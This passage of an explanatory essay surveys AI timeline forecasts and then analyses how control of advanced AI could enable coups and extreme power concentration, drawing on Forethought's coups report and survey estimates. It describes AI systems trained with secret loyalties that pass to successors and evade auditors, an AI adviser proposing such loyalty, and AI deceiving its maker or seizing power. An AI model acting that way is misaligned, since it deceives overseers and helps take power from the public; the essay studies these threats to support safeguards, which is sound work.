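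### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines many of these factors in a calculation with three stages. The first estimates when AI could replace a leading company's entire coding staff, by extending METR's time horizons and adjusting for the growth of computing power, the number of researchers and the help that AI already gives. The second estimates how long AI would then take to match the best human researcher's "taste" in choosing and interpreting experiments, at which point AI could automate AI research completely. The third models AI improving itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Running the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities gives a range of dates.

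Some of those values come from data, and the rest are guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 adjustable quantities, compared with eight in METR's alternative. According to the paper, one of the 33, which governs whether longer tasks get easier to master, could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

The project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its model for the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, forecast a superhuman coder in 2027 to 2028, while its December 2025 model forecast one in about 2032. The delay came mostly from correcting flaws in the earlier model rather than from new evidence. That model had not properly allowed for research getting harder, had overstated how much early AI would help (partly because of a programming error), and had left out computing power for experiments.

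The December model also made an explosion less likely. With computing power fixed and only research taste improving, each doubling took 20% longer than the last in the median case, which roughly corresponds to an r of 0.8 in the simple model. In *AI 2027*, each doubling had taken about 30% less time than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 2. But doublings still got faster in 38% of the new simulations. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year, and a 60% chance within three years.

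In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's horizons were growing faster than expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 had so impressed him that he cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. That cut shows how much the model depends on judgement. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) considered it unclear whether any particular horizon corresponds to automated coding, and had added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

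Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the largest revision on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that AI that could replace the researchers would arrive before 2029.

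METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason the group changed its dates. The group calculates from it that AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4%. That miss is a good reason to distrust the old dates, and also a reason for caution about the new ones, which come partly from the same model, keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate. If Anthropic's overall acceleration were at the bottom of METR's plausible range (1.3 times), much of the case for 2027 would disappear. Several simpler extrapolations also point to late 2027 or mid-2028, but they use Anthropic's figures or staff members' reports of their own productivity, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

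Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as the original *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%.

### What 25 researchers said

In August and September 2025, before most of this evidence existed, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from universities, and from a few other organisations. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Someone could share that judgement about danger while thinking an intelligence explosion unlikely.

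Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of steady improvements, while academics more often thought automating AI research would require new breakthroughs. Each side offered explanations for the disagreement. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another, and one academic said raising such ideas at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical participants replied that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors.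 Company researchers themselves said strong believers often leave universities to join them. One company researcher named a 40-hour time horizon as a milestone to watch for, and GPT-6 Astra reached roughly that a year later. This supports the company researchers' view of the speed of progress, though OpenAI's agents still fail at much of the company's ordinary research.

The 25 researchers aren't a representative sample of the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal contacts. They also used an AI system to classify some of the answers. The interviews are therefore more useful for the reasons people gave than for the totals. Six of the researchers worried about power, saying that whoever automated AI research first could use it to pull further ahead and that others might never catch up. Of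 the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release such systems, half expected the companies to keep them for their own use.

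## How control of human-level AI could become power over everyone else

A company that keeps its best AI for its own use has a valuable tool, but it doesn't yet rule anyone. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse, leak or strike. The fear is that whoever controls human-level AI could use it to replace them.

### Why rulers need other people

In October 1973, US President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line obeyed, but the refusals helped turn the dismissal into a national scandal. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar cite this episode in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), along with soldiers who refused to help in coups and employees who exposed their own companies. They call such reluctance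 "a crucial check on power".

A plot that needs many helpers is also harder to hide. If 50 people each have an independent 5% chance of giving a plot away, it has about an 8% chance of staying secret. With five people, the chance is about 77%.

Military coups show most clearly how much depends on subordinates' decisions. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a record of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. He concluded that a coup is more like a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, than like a battle or an election. Most officers don't want to fire on their own army and want to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do.

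A simple version of the game shows how this works. Let q be an officer's estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed, S the benefit of ending up on the winning side rather than the losing one, and d the value he places on staying loyal to the government whoever wins. He joins the coup if

qS > (1 − q)S + d

which is the same as

q > 1/2 + d/(2S)

If S is 10 and d is 2, he joins once he thinks the coup has more than a 60% chance of succeeding, even though he would prefer it to fail. Plotters therefore seize broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won. Singh calls this kind of bluff "making a fact", according to a review of the book in Australian Outlook.

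A coup can also fail when the plotters have far more force than their opponents, as happened in the Soviet Union in 1991. According to Singh's account, which the historian Danny Orbach summarises in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Boris Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters had no support. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and they called off the attack on parliament.

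Singh also concluded that ideology and street protest hardly affect the outcome, but his evidence for this is weaker. Seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Orbach points to Japan in February 1936, when some generals sympathised with a revolt by junior officers until the emperor, whom they considered divine, ordered the army to crush it. In the simple model, d was then larger than S, so a loyal officer would not have joined the coup however likely he thought it was to succeed. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds a case from Singh's own book, the 1967 attempt in Ghana, which collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters.

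Singh's theory therefore explains undecided officers better than committed ones. That helps explain why established democracies seldom have military coups. Their officers mostly believe in the constitution and expect their colleagues to do the same, so d is high and q is low.

### Three ways AI could remove the check

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assume AI systems that surpass top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. These capabilities go well beyond AGI in Bengio's sense. They estimate that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy needed about as much computation as a human brain. Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American employee.

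They name three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

A leader could openly demand a loyal workforce. In one of the report's examples, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers during a dispute with a rival. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which takes priority. The robots carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers would have refused. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson says current US law might even permit robots that simply follow the president. He thinks this would violate the Constitution's intent, but its text doesn't cover robot armies.

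Good rules would be hard to write even if everyone wanted them. An AI system might have to decide what to do when a president and a court disagree about the law. It would also have less information about current events than a human officer, and someone could feed it false reports. According to the report, scrutiny of military AI will probably be strong in normal times but may weaken during wars and emergencies, when leaders can demand quick deployment.

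A secret loyalty makes the same threat harder to see. Davidson and his colleagues think the head of an AI company is the most likely person to create one. If AI does most of a company's research, few employees may be able to notice, and a disloyal system could help make its successors disloyal too. Davidson and his colleagues say that creating a secret loyalty would be very difficult today. Whether it gets easier depends on whether methods for hiding an AI's aims improve faster than methods for detecting them, which nobody knows. An outside auditor would be at a disadvantage if the company had much better AI than the auditor did.

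Exclusive access means a few people can use AI far better than anyone else's. They could ask it how to win elections, exploit gaps in a constitution or break into an opponent's computers. Davidson thinks strategic planning may develop later than coding and mathematics, because a computer can't quickly check whether a political plan was good. He also finds it "a lot less clear" that a president could stage a coup with exclusive access alone. Its most likely use would be to work out how to get loyal AI into the army and the ministries.

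AI would also make it more plausible for a company to stage a coup. Private firms have rarely overthrown governments, and Davidson's main example is an American fruit company that arranged a coup in a poor country. Arms manufacturers have never used their weapons to take over the United States, partly because they don't employ the soldiers who use them and partly because several competing firms supply the army. Both obstacles would disappear if robots did the fighting and one company's AI designed most of them.

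### A scenario from appointment to takeover

The report combines the risk factors in a fictional case. In 2030, the US government puts all advanced AI development under a single body, Project Prometheus, and gives wide authority to its head, Dr Nathan Reeves. The table lists the events of the story and the people who could still stop them. Most of the safeguards come from the report's recommendations.

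| What happens | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|
| The government merges AI development into one project under Reeves | Legislators could keep several projects going, or require joint decisions by several officials |
| Reeves replaces human researchers with AI that answers only to him | Staff could object, leak or refuse to leave; rules could keep separate human teams in charge of separate stages |
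| Reeves fears that Pentagon officials will misuse the technology, and his private AI adviser suggests making future systems secretly loyal to him | Developers could have trained the adviser to refuse; other people could review its conversations |
| Each generation of AI passes the loyalty on, and outside testers miss it | Auditors with full access could find it, especially with the help of AI from an independent project |
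| The armed forces adopt drones, tanks and communication networks that are loyal to Reeves | Commanders could buy from independent suppliers, keep human units and insist on simple off-switches |
| The president tries to escalate a foreign conflict; Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state | Only forces outside his control could resist, along with any workers whom the country still needs |

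Safeguards take the least effort early on, when they are also hardest to justify. Reeves breaks no law when he replaces his researchers, and most people would see it as ordinary cost-cutting. At first he distrusts the Pentagon, as a reasonable person in his job might, and doesn't want to rule the country.

The safeguards against Reeves aren't independent, so he is more likely to get past all of them than if they were. The researchers he removes at the second stage are the people who might have read the adviser's logs at the third and warned the auditors at the fourth. If there were five independent safeguards after his appointment, each with an even chance of stopping him, he would get past all of them about 3% of the time. In the scenario, he also starts with two large advantages, a technical lead over every competitor and a military that buys from one source. Without either of them, his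 plan would probably fail.

### Power without a coup

Reeves's takeover happens on a particular day, but an elected leader who removes checks one at a time might never give opponents such an obvious moment to resist. Davidson's main historical example is Venezuela. It was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 observers widely considered it authoritarian. Its leaders filled the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changed the law to strengthen the presidency. Political scientists sometimes call the end of this process an executive coup, but they may disagree about when the coup took place.

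AI could help such a leader in fairly mundane ways. Governments seldom use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a tax office could examine every opposition donor's accounts line by line, and each audit might be lawful on its own. The leader could also use AI to replace officials who would have slowed the work down or told a newspaper about it. A particular concern in the report is the automation of bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. All of this could happen well before the military scenarios because it doesn't require robot soldiers.

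A company might gain power by growing. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a scenario called "outgrowing the world", in which one company or country ends up with 99% of all production. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which Hadshar wrote, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's output and no company earns as much as 1%. If a company with a 1% share doubled its output every year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would pass half of world output in about seven years. At 10% growth a year, it would take about 70 years. As Hadshar acknowledges, the scenario therefore depends on an intelligence explosion that spreads from software to factories. During those seven years, governments could tax the company, regulate it or break it up, unless it had already gained too much influence over them.

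The "intelligence curse" argument applies even if no single company dominates AI. It draws on the "resource curse", in which states that rely on oil or diamonds for revenue tend to neglect their citizens because they don't depend on citizens' taxes. If most public revenue came from AI, a government would lose a practical reason to keep its people educated, healthy and content, and people would lose the ability to strike.

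Norway is a counterexample, since it has plenty of oil and a strong democracy. Hadshar gives two possible explanations. The first is that Norway had good institutions before it found oil, which would be encouraging for today's democracies. The second is that Norway depends less on oil, which provides only about 30% of its revenue, compared with roughly 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. That would be less encouraging, because Hadshar expects that AI could eventually provide nearly all of a government's revenue. Norway's case can't settle which explanation is right, because both conditions hold there.

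Retired and unemployed people keep the vote in democracies although they produce little, so economic usefulness can't be the only source of political rights. Hadshar accepts this and doesn't expect the United States to abolish voting, but worries that elections would decide less and less. Parties would use biased AI to help choose their candidates, voters would pick whoever promised the largest handouts, and a few wealthy people would settle foreign policy and investment among themselves. This seems more plausible than the abolition of elections, but it is harder to test because people already disagree about how much elections decide.

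People could take a long time to lose their bargaining power, and the loss might not be steady. A community nurse whose AI assistant reads the notes and checks the drugs still has to change the dressings. If AI takes over office work first, people who can do physical work may become more valuable for a while, and a nurses' strike would be more powerful than it is today. Hadshar sees this as a chance for people to strengthen their institutions while they still have leverage.

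*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues more broadly that ordinary incentives could erode human influence over the economy, the state and other large systems, even without a sudden breakthrough in AI or an AI with openly hostile goals. A firm replaces staff with AI because its competitors do, a ministry follows, and eventually people have little say in how either works. Nobody has to plan this, and the people nominally in charge may lose influence too. The argument is therefore only partly about abuse by those who control AI, though they could take advantage of a public that had already lost its leverage.

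*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This assumption is questionable because people who are losing their jobs and influence might vote to slow AI down, or disrupt it in other ways, long before they lose the ability to do so.

### Why the power might last

Autocrats usually depend on allies who may turn against them, and every autocrat eventually dies. Davidson and his colleagues argue that AI could remove the first weakness and reduce the second. A ruler could use AI to replace even the people who helped him take power, and he could leave behind AI systems that keep pursuing his goals after his death. Protest would achieve little if the country didn't need the protesters' work and machines did the policing.

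The leading AI country could also extend its rule abroad. Davidson thinks today's United States would be unlikely to dominate other countries, because its companies compete to sell AI to foreigners and many powerful Americans value trade and allies. But an American dictator could force the companies to charge foreigners extortionate prices, or not to sell to them at all.

"Indefinitely" is a much stronger claim than "for a long time". A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year has an even chance of surviving for about 14 years. If AI cut the annual risk to 0.5%, that period would rise to about 138 years, but a regime with any constant risk of falling will eventually fall. To last indefinitely, it would have to keep reducing the risk, while foreign rivals, accidents and its own AI systems could still threaten it.

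A permanent dictatorship would also need AI that stayed loyal through many generations of replacement, including after the ruler had died and could no longer correct it. That is a harder technical problem than getting AI to obey during a coup. Economic decline might also weaken the regime, since free societies have generally been good at producing wealth. Davidson suggests that a dictator could keep markets and use loyal AI only for important decisions, but says he hasn't thought much about whether this would work. So it is plausible that such a regime would outlast ordinary dictatorships, but speculative that it would last forever.

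### Objections

AI might refuse to help someone seize power, unless its controller had trained the refusals away. A thousand officers would each decide separately whether to take part, but a thousand copies of one model would mostly make the same decision. Reliable refusal would therefore stop a plot everywhere at once, but a single successful change to the model would remove that refusal from every copy. The report recommends training AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups, so refusal is more a proposed safeguard against what the theory describes than an objection to the theory.

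AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, objected that the United States began with an illegal rebellion, which machines that always enforced existing law might have crushed. Davidson agreed that the proposal could make too much permanent, and said that the design of any automated army will determine whom it supports in a constitutional crisis, whether or not anyone chose this carefully.

A better objection is that rivals will have AI too. Davidson replies that a president's opponents can't install their own software in the army's robots, however good it is, and that their AI would have no legal authority inside a ministry. This reply is convincing when a head of state openly controls the machines, but much less so when a company is trying to seize power. If two developers had similar abilities, each could check the other's systems for hidden loyalties, and the armed forces could let one company's AI operate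 a robot while another's was able to switch it off. The objection to the idea of a corporate coup therefore remains strong as long as no company has a large lead.

Armies also buy new technology slowly. When 80,000 Hours raised this, Hadshar replied that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years, and that a long delay followed by a sudden rush would be more dangerous than steady adoption. Hadshar added that plotters wouldn't have to automate the whole army, since a single battalion has sometimes been enough to take over a country.

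The Manhattan Project is a weak comparison because it produced a new weapon but didn't replace the people in the rest of the army. The argument about battalions also still depends on human cooperation, which AI was supposed to make unnecessary. A small force wins only if everyone else stands aside, and in Turkey they didn't. Slow automation seems to be the strongest objection to the military scenarios through 2036, unless a war speeds up procurement. The objection is weak in the case of an elected leader who automates tax offices and ministries, because office work needs no robots.

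Davidson himself raises the related problem that a modern military would use hundreds of specialised systems, designed and checked by different people, and that it might be impossible to give one company hidden control over them all. The plotters would also risk someone discovering a better test years later and applying it to an old model. A president who demands loyalty in public has neither problem, so the corporate route looks harder than the presidential one.

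AI will help defenders as well, and almost nobody wants a dictatorship. Journalists could use it to search government records, engineers to repair weak software and courts to keep up with a flood of new rules. Hadshar shares some of this hope but doubts that ordinary people will have AI as good as that of the most powerful organisations. Existing checks on power also developed at human speed, and people can't organise against something they haven't noticed or don't understand. The result probably depends on who gets the best systems first. Davidson and his colleagues want the people who protect critical computers to have the strongest cyber tools before anyone else, which would put defenders ahead at least for a time.

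The remaining objection is that a leader who uses AI to take power could lose that power to the AI. Filan argued that this should especially frighten the head of a company. A system that can hide its loyalty from the public might also be hiding a different loyalty from its maker, and someone who already has a comfortable life might not accept even a 5% chance of that. Davidson replied that being able to deceive isn't the same as wanting to, and that a company willing to sell the system has already accepted some risk of this. But he conceded that a plotter would probably have to spread the AI through the armed forces faster than planned. He said the added danger "provides some hope".

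That hope depends on what the leader believes. A cautious leader might give up the plan, but a reckless one, or one who wrongly trusted the company's safety tests, would go ahead. The coup could then succeed for a while before the AI took power from the leader.

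## Estimates of how likely abuse is

Few people have tried to estimate how likely it is that someone will use advanced AI to seize or entrench power. They have no past cases to count, since nobody has yet had the kind of AI the theory describes. The field is also small. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, names Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI as the groups doing most of the work. Forethought has published the most specific estimate.

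### Rule by fewer than 25 people

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the LessWrong user nonplus, appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026. It estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem.

This outcome is much more extreme than an ordinary dictatorship. It would not include a president using AI to abolish elections in one country while the rest of the world stayed independent, or a committee of 200 ruling the whole world. But a national takeover could lead to a global one. In a 2025 post introducing Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggested that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup first in the United States, or in whichever country led in superhuman AI.

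Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders account for about 8 percentage points, and the other routes account for about 15, or two-thirds of the total.

According to nonplus, the company figure is low because a company's own government can notice that it is gaining too much power and intervene. An autocrat doesn't face that obstacle because he already runs the state. A partnership between a president and a company doesn't face it either, since the official who would normally stop the company is on its side. The president contributes legal authority and the army the company lacks, and the company contributes the AI he can't build.

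### From 23% to an overall chance

The 23% applies only if both assumptions hold. To get the overall chance of this outcome, a reader has to multiply:

P(superintelligence this century) × P(alignment solved, if superintelligence arrives) × 0.23

The values for the two assumptions in this table are invented, to show how much they matter:

| Superintelligence this century | Alignment solved, if it arrives | Overall chance, all routes | Overall chance, company leaders only |
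|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 17% | 6% |
| 70% | 50% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% | 1% |

Two people who accept the 23% figure can therefore reach estimates of the overall risk of abuse that differ by a factor of seven. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard gets a low estimate only because they expect AI to escape everyone's control.

The products also leave out takeovers in which an assumption fails. A ruler could entrench himself with AI that falls short of superintelligence or that obeys him only most of the time. In the middle row, there is a 65% chance that at least one assumption fails. If a takeover had a 5% chance in those cases, it would add about three percentage points and bring the total to 11%.

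The estimate is also not limited to the next decade. If superintelligence had a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and alignment again had an even chance, multiplying these by the 23% would give about 3%. This assumes the 23% still applies if superintelligence arrives early. It might be higher in that case, because governments would have had less time to prepare. The takeover itself might come years after the technology.

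### How much is intuition

nonplus says openly that the ranges are wide and that the numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model. The model doesn't make them much more objective, because its inputs are also gut estimates, only more detailed ones.

Breaking a question into steps can expose a weak assumption, but it can also magnify a consistent bias. Suppose a takeover requires four steps and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance, which makes about 6% overall. The overall figure should be 13% if the true chance of each step is 60%, and below 3% if it is 40%. Few people can tell a 40% chance from a 60% chance for events that have never happened.

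The ranking of the routes is more reliable than the 23% figure, because heads of government would still account for most of the risk even if every estimate were double what it should be. But a mistake about one obstacle could change the ranking, and critics have questioned both how easy the autocrat's route is and how hard the company's is.

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) thinks autocrats will find it harder than they expect to replace people with AI. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, which summarises an article written with Bruce Schneier for *Foreign Affairs*, Gunitsky argues that a ruler who replaces officials with AI comes to depend on the few engineers who maintain it. The ruler can't judge their work, and they can decide what he sees. During a revolt, they could let alerts arrive a few hours late. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital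 praetorians", after the Roman guards who helped bring down emperors.

This is a good argument about the AI of the next few years. It doesn't rule out control by fewer than 25 people, because a ruler and 20 engineers would qualify, but depending on those engineers would make the ruler less secure. The argument is weaker for superintelligence, which could presumably maintain and retrain itself. Gunitsky expects AI to need engineers "at least for the foreseeable future", though a prominent AI researcher told him this summer that AI would soon be fully autonomous.

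Gunitsky also points out that most autocracies can't build leading AI systems and will have to rent them. The United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to take over half of its federal government's operations within two years, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate its largest AI data centre. Very few autocracies, perhaps only China, could therefore overtake the democracies. Even in China, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build the best models. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) likewise argues that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression.

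### Could a company get past its government?

In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar wrote that some people who worry about deliberate power grabs mostly fear the head of an AI company taking over the world, while others mostly fear a head of state doing so. Hadshar also warned readers not to treat the 80,000 Hours profile on the subject as a consensus view.

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a company might be able to, starting with the use of AI for defence. Developers already need AI to find and fix software faults before somebody else's AI exploits them. Auditors may come to need AI to catch fraud, and police and armies may need it to stop drones. Governments can currently choose their supplier because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in AI capability for the last couple of years.

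An intelligence explosion could take that choice away, because a lead of a few months would then mean a much larger difference in ability. If AI doubles in ability every six months, a company three months ahead has systems 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes them eight times as capable, and if it doubles every two weeks, about 90 times. Other companies' AI might then be useless against the leader's, and the state would have to rely on the leader's AI to protect it from that same AI.

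The company could use this position to sell the army and the police AI that it has trained to obey the chief executive, which Cotra compares to having foreign double agents run the government. It could instead sell nothing and use its best AI to design weapons that threaten the US military.

Cotra doesn't give a probability for either, but writes that there is "a good chance" that a small lead would turn into a vast one, and calls the development of such weapons plausible if AI improves fast enough. These claims can't be compared directly with an 8% estimate, but they could be consistent with it. For example, if a fast explosion with one clear leader has a 25% chance, and a company takes over in a quarter of those cases and in 2% of the others, the total chance of a company takeover is about 8%.

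Cotra and nonplus disagree about whether a government could act in time. nonplus assumes that a government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. In Cotra's first scenario, the government can see the danger but can no longer respond, because its forces run on the company's AI. In the second, the company keeps its best system to itself, so officials might not find out how far ahead it is until it is too late. The size of the company's lead matters in both scenarios, because the government could buy AI from a rival that was only slightly behind.

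Events in 2026 favour nonplus, at least for now. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Gunitsky recounts that Anthropic complied by shutting them off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A company that had gained power over the state wouldn't have needed to comply. But the order didn't take the models away from Anthropic itself, and the danger in Cotra's second scenario comes from what a company does with AI it hasn't released.

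The same gap appears in what experts expect governments to do. In a survey that closed two days before the order, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The June order didn't count because both models were already on sale. Experts who expected a longer wait argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it. A government that acts only after a product is released would be slow to notice an AI system that its developer never released.

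A company's own board might not provide much protection either. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, AGI developed by a private company will by default answer to either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. Those bodies were neither designed nor tested for controlling political power, and a chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it. Forethought tentatively concludes that it would be better for a government to lead the first AGI project. If nonplus is right, though, that could increase the danger by giving the technology to a head of government, the official involved in most of the 23%.

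A reader called Linch similarly argued in reply to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation of the AI companies is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch might then decide what goals developers train into the most advanced AI. Cotra would prefer to require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with an outside body checking that they do both. The first rule would end exclusive access, but it would also give very capable AI to more people who might misuse it.

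### Authoritarian governments by 2040

The LEAP survey that asked about restrictions on AI releases, the panel's ninth, also covered a less extreme outcome than global rule by a few people. It ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included a question on how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. The panel used the Democracy Index of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company, which currently classes two of the ten, China and Russia, as authoritarian.

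The median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries in the group to stay at about two. Assuming AI progress follows LEAP's rapid scenario for 2030, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. To reach four, two of the eight large democracies (the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada) would have to become authoritarian.

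These answers are consistent if most experts don't expect rapid progress. For example, if rapid progress has a 20% chance, and the chance of four or more authoritarian states is 25% with it and 5% without it, the overall chance of four or more is 9%. Two is then still the best single guess.

It is also possible to estimate what 25% implies for a single country. If each of the eight democracies has the same chance p of becoming authoritarian by 2040, and they are independent of one another, the chance that at least two do so is

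1 − (1 − p)⁸ − 8p(1 − p)⁷

If each large democracy independently had about a 12% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that at least two would do so would be 25%, matching the experts' median answer. The chance of at least three would be about 6%, close to the experts' 5%. The median answers therefore suggest that the experts were imagining one or two countries becoming authoritarian for separate reasons. If they had expected AI to make several large democracies authoritarian together, they would probably have put the chance of at least three much closer to the chance of at least two.

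A 12% chance in fourteen years is high for countries like Germany or Canada. According to the EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), the scores of full democracies have been extremely stable over the index's 19 years. Scores worldwide also steadied in 2025 after eight years of decline, with the United States as the "glaring exception". But some of the eight countries are not full democracies by the EIU's standard, and the experts were imagining a world with much more powerful AI than has existed during the index's history.

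The V-Dem Institute (2026) at the University of Gothenburg gives a less reassuring picture. It reports that nearly a quarter of the world's countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025, including Italy, Britain and the United States, three of the eight in LEAP's question. The EIU has two categories between full democracy and authoritarian rule, so a country could lose a great deal of freedom without being counted as authoritarian.

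### Whether AI is the cause

LEAP's question counts democracies that become authoritarian for any reason, whether or not AI was the cause. Two that did so after a war or a financial crisis would count just as much as two whose leaders had used AI to take over. The decline that V-Dem describes is already under way without human-level AI, and it could continue whatever happens to the technology.

Many of the experts did have AI in mind. Those who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. They also expected it to make more political outcomes possible, and thought more of the new ones would be undemocratic than democratic.

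Estimating how much AI adds would also require the chance of four or more authoritarian states under slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary includes the experts' answers for rapid progress and for the future in general, but not for slow progress. If the figure for slow progress were 10%, the difference would be 15 percentage points. AI wouldn't account for all of that difference, because an expert might think rapid progress is most likely in a world where governments are already racing for military advantage or have stopped regulating companies.

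The median expert on the panel gives a 10% chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within some five-year period by 2100 if progress is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow. These estimates exclude most political abuse, such as a dictatorship that lasted for centuries but killed fewer people. They also cover cases where no human abused AI, such as an AI system killing billions on its own initiative.

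The experts also gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. The 62% therefore mostly reflects the risk of accidents and attacks, and is weak evidence of whether a president or a chief executive would abuse AI.

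### What researchers say they fear

Surveys of AI researchers suggest that either most of them or hardly any worry about abuse, depending on the question. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 73% of respondents rated authoritarian rulers' use of AI a substantial or extreme concern. Six of the survey's eleven scenarios received one of those two ratings from more than half of respondents, and the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, received one from 86%.

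The University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers included an open question, and few of the answers mentioned existential threats. Such threats are partly a different subject from abuse, since an authoritarian government can use AI to control its people without threatening humanity's survival. The open format also has a large effect on what people mention.

Suppose 730 of 1,000 researchers think authoritarian control deserves substantial concern, but only 40 consider it the most important danger. If a survey lists the danger and asks researchers to rate it, 73% will express substantial concern. If it asks an open question and they write down only their main worry, 4% will mention it. The same opinions could therefore support a headline about widespread alarm or one about indifference.

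Both formats have a weakness. A list reminds people of dangers they might never have thought of, and they can call every scenario on it a substantial concern. People asked an open question tend to name whatever is familiar or in the news, so they may leave out a danger that they consider serious but remote. Assigning researchers at random to one format or the other would show how much the format affects the fears they report.

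Neither format measures probability, so the 73% could include researchers with very different expectations. One might give an AI-enabled dictatorship a 2% chance and still call it an extreme concern, as most people would if a nearby nuclear reactor had a 2% chance of melting down. Another might be certain that governments will use AI to watch their citizens, as some already do, but expect nothing worse.

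The list also covered rulers but not the heads of AI companies, so it can't settle the disagreement between Cotra and nonplus. AI researchers might not be the best people to settle it anyway. They know more than most about how quickly one company could pull ahead of the others, but people who study governments are better placed to judge whether a government would notice and act.

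## Experiments on obedient AI agents and political persuasion

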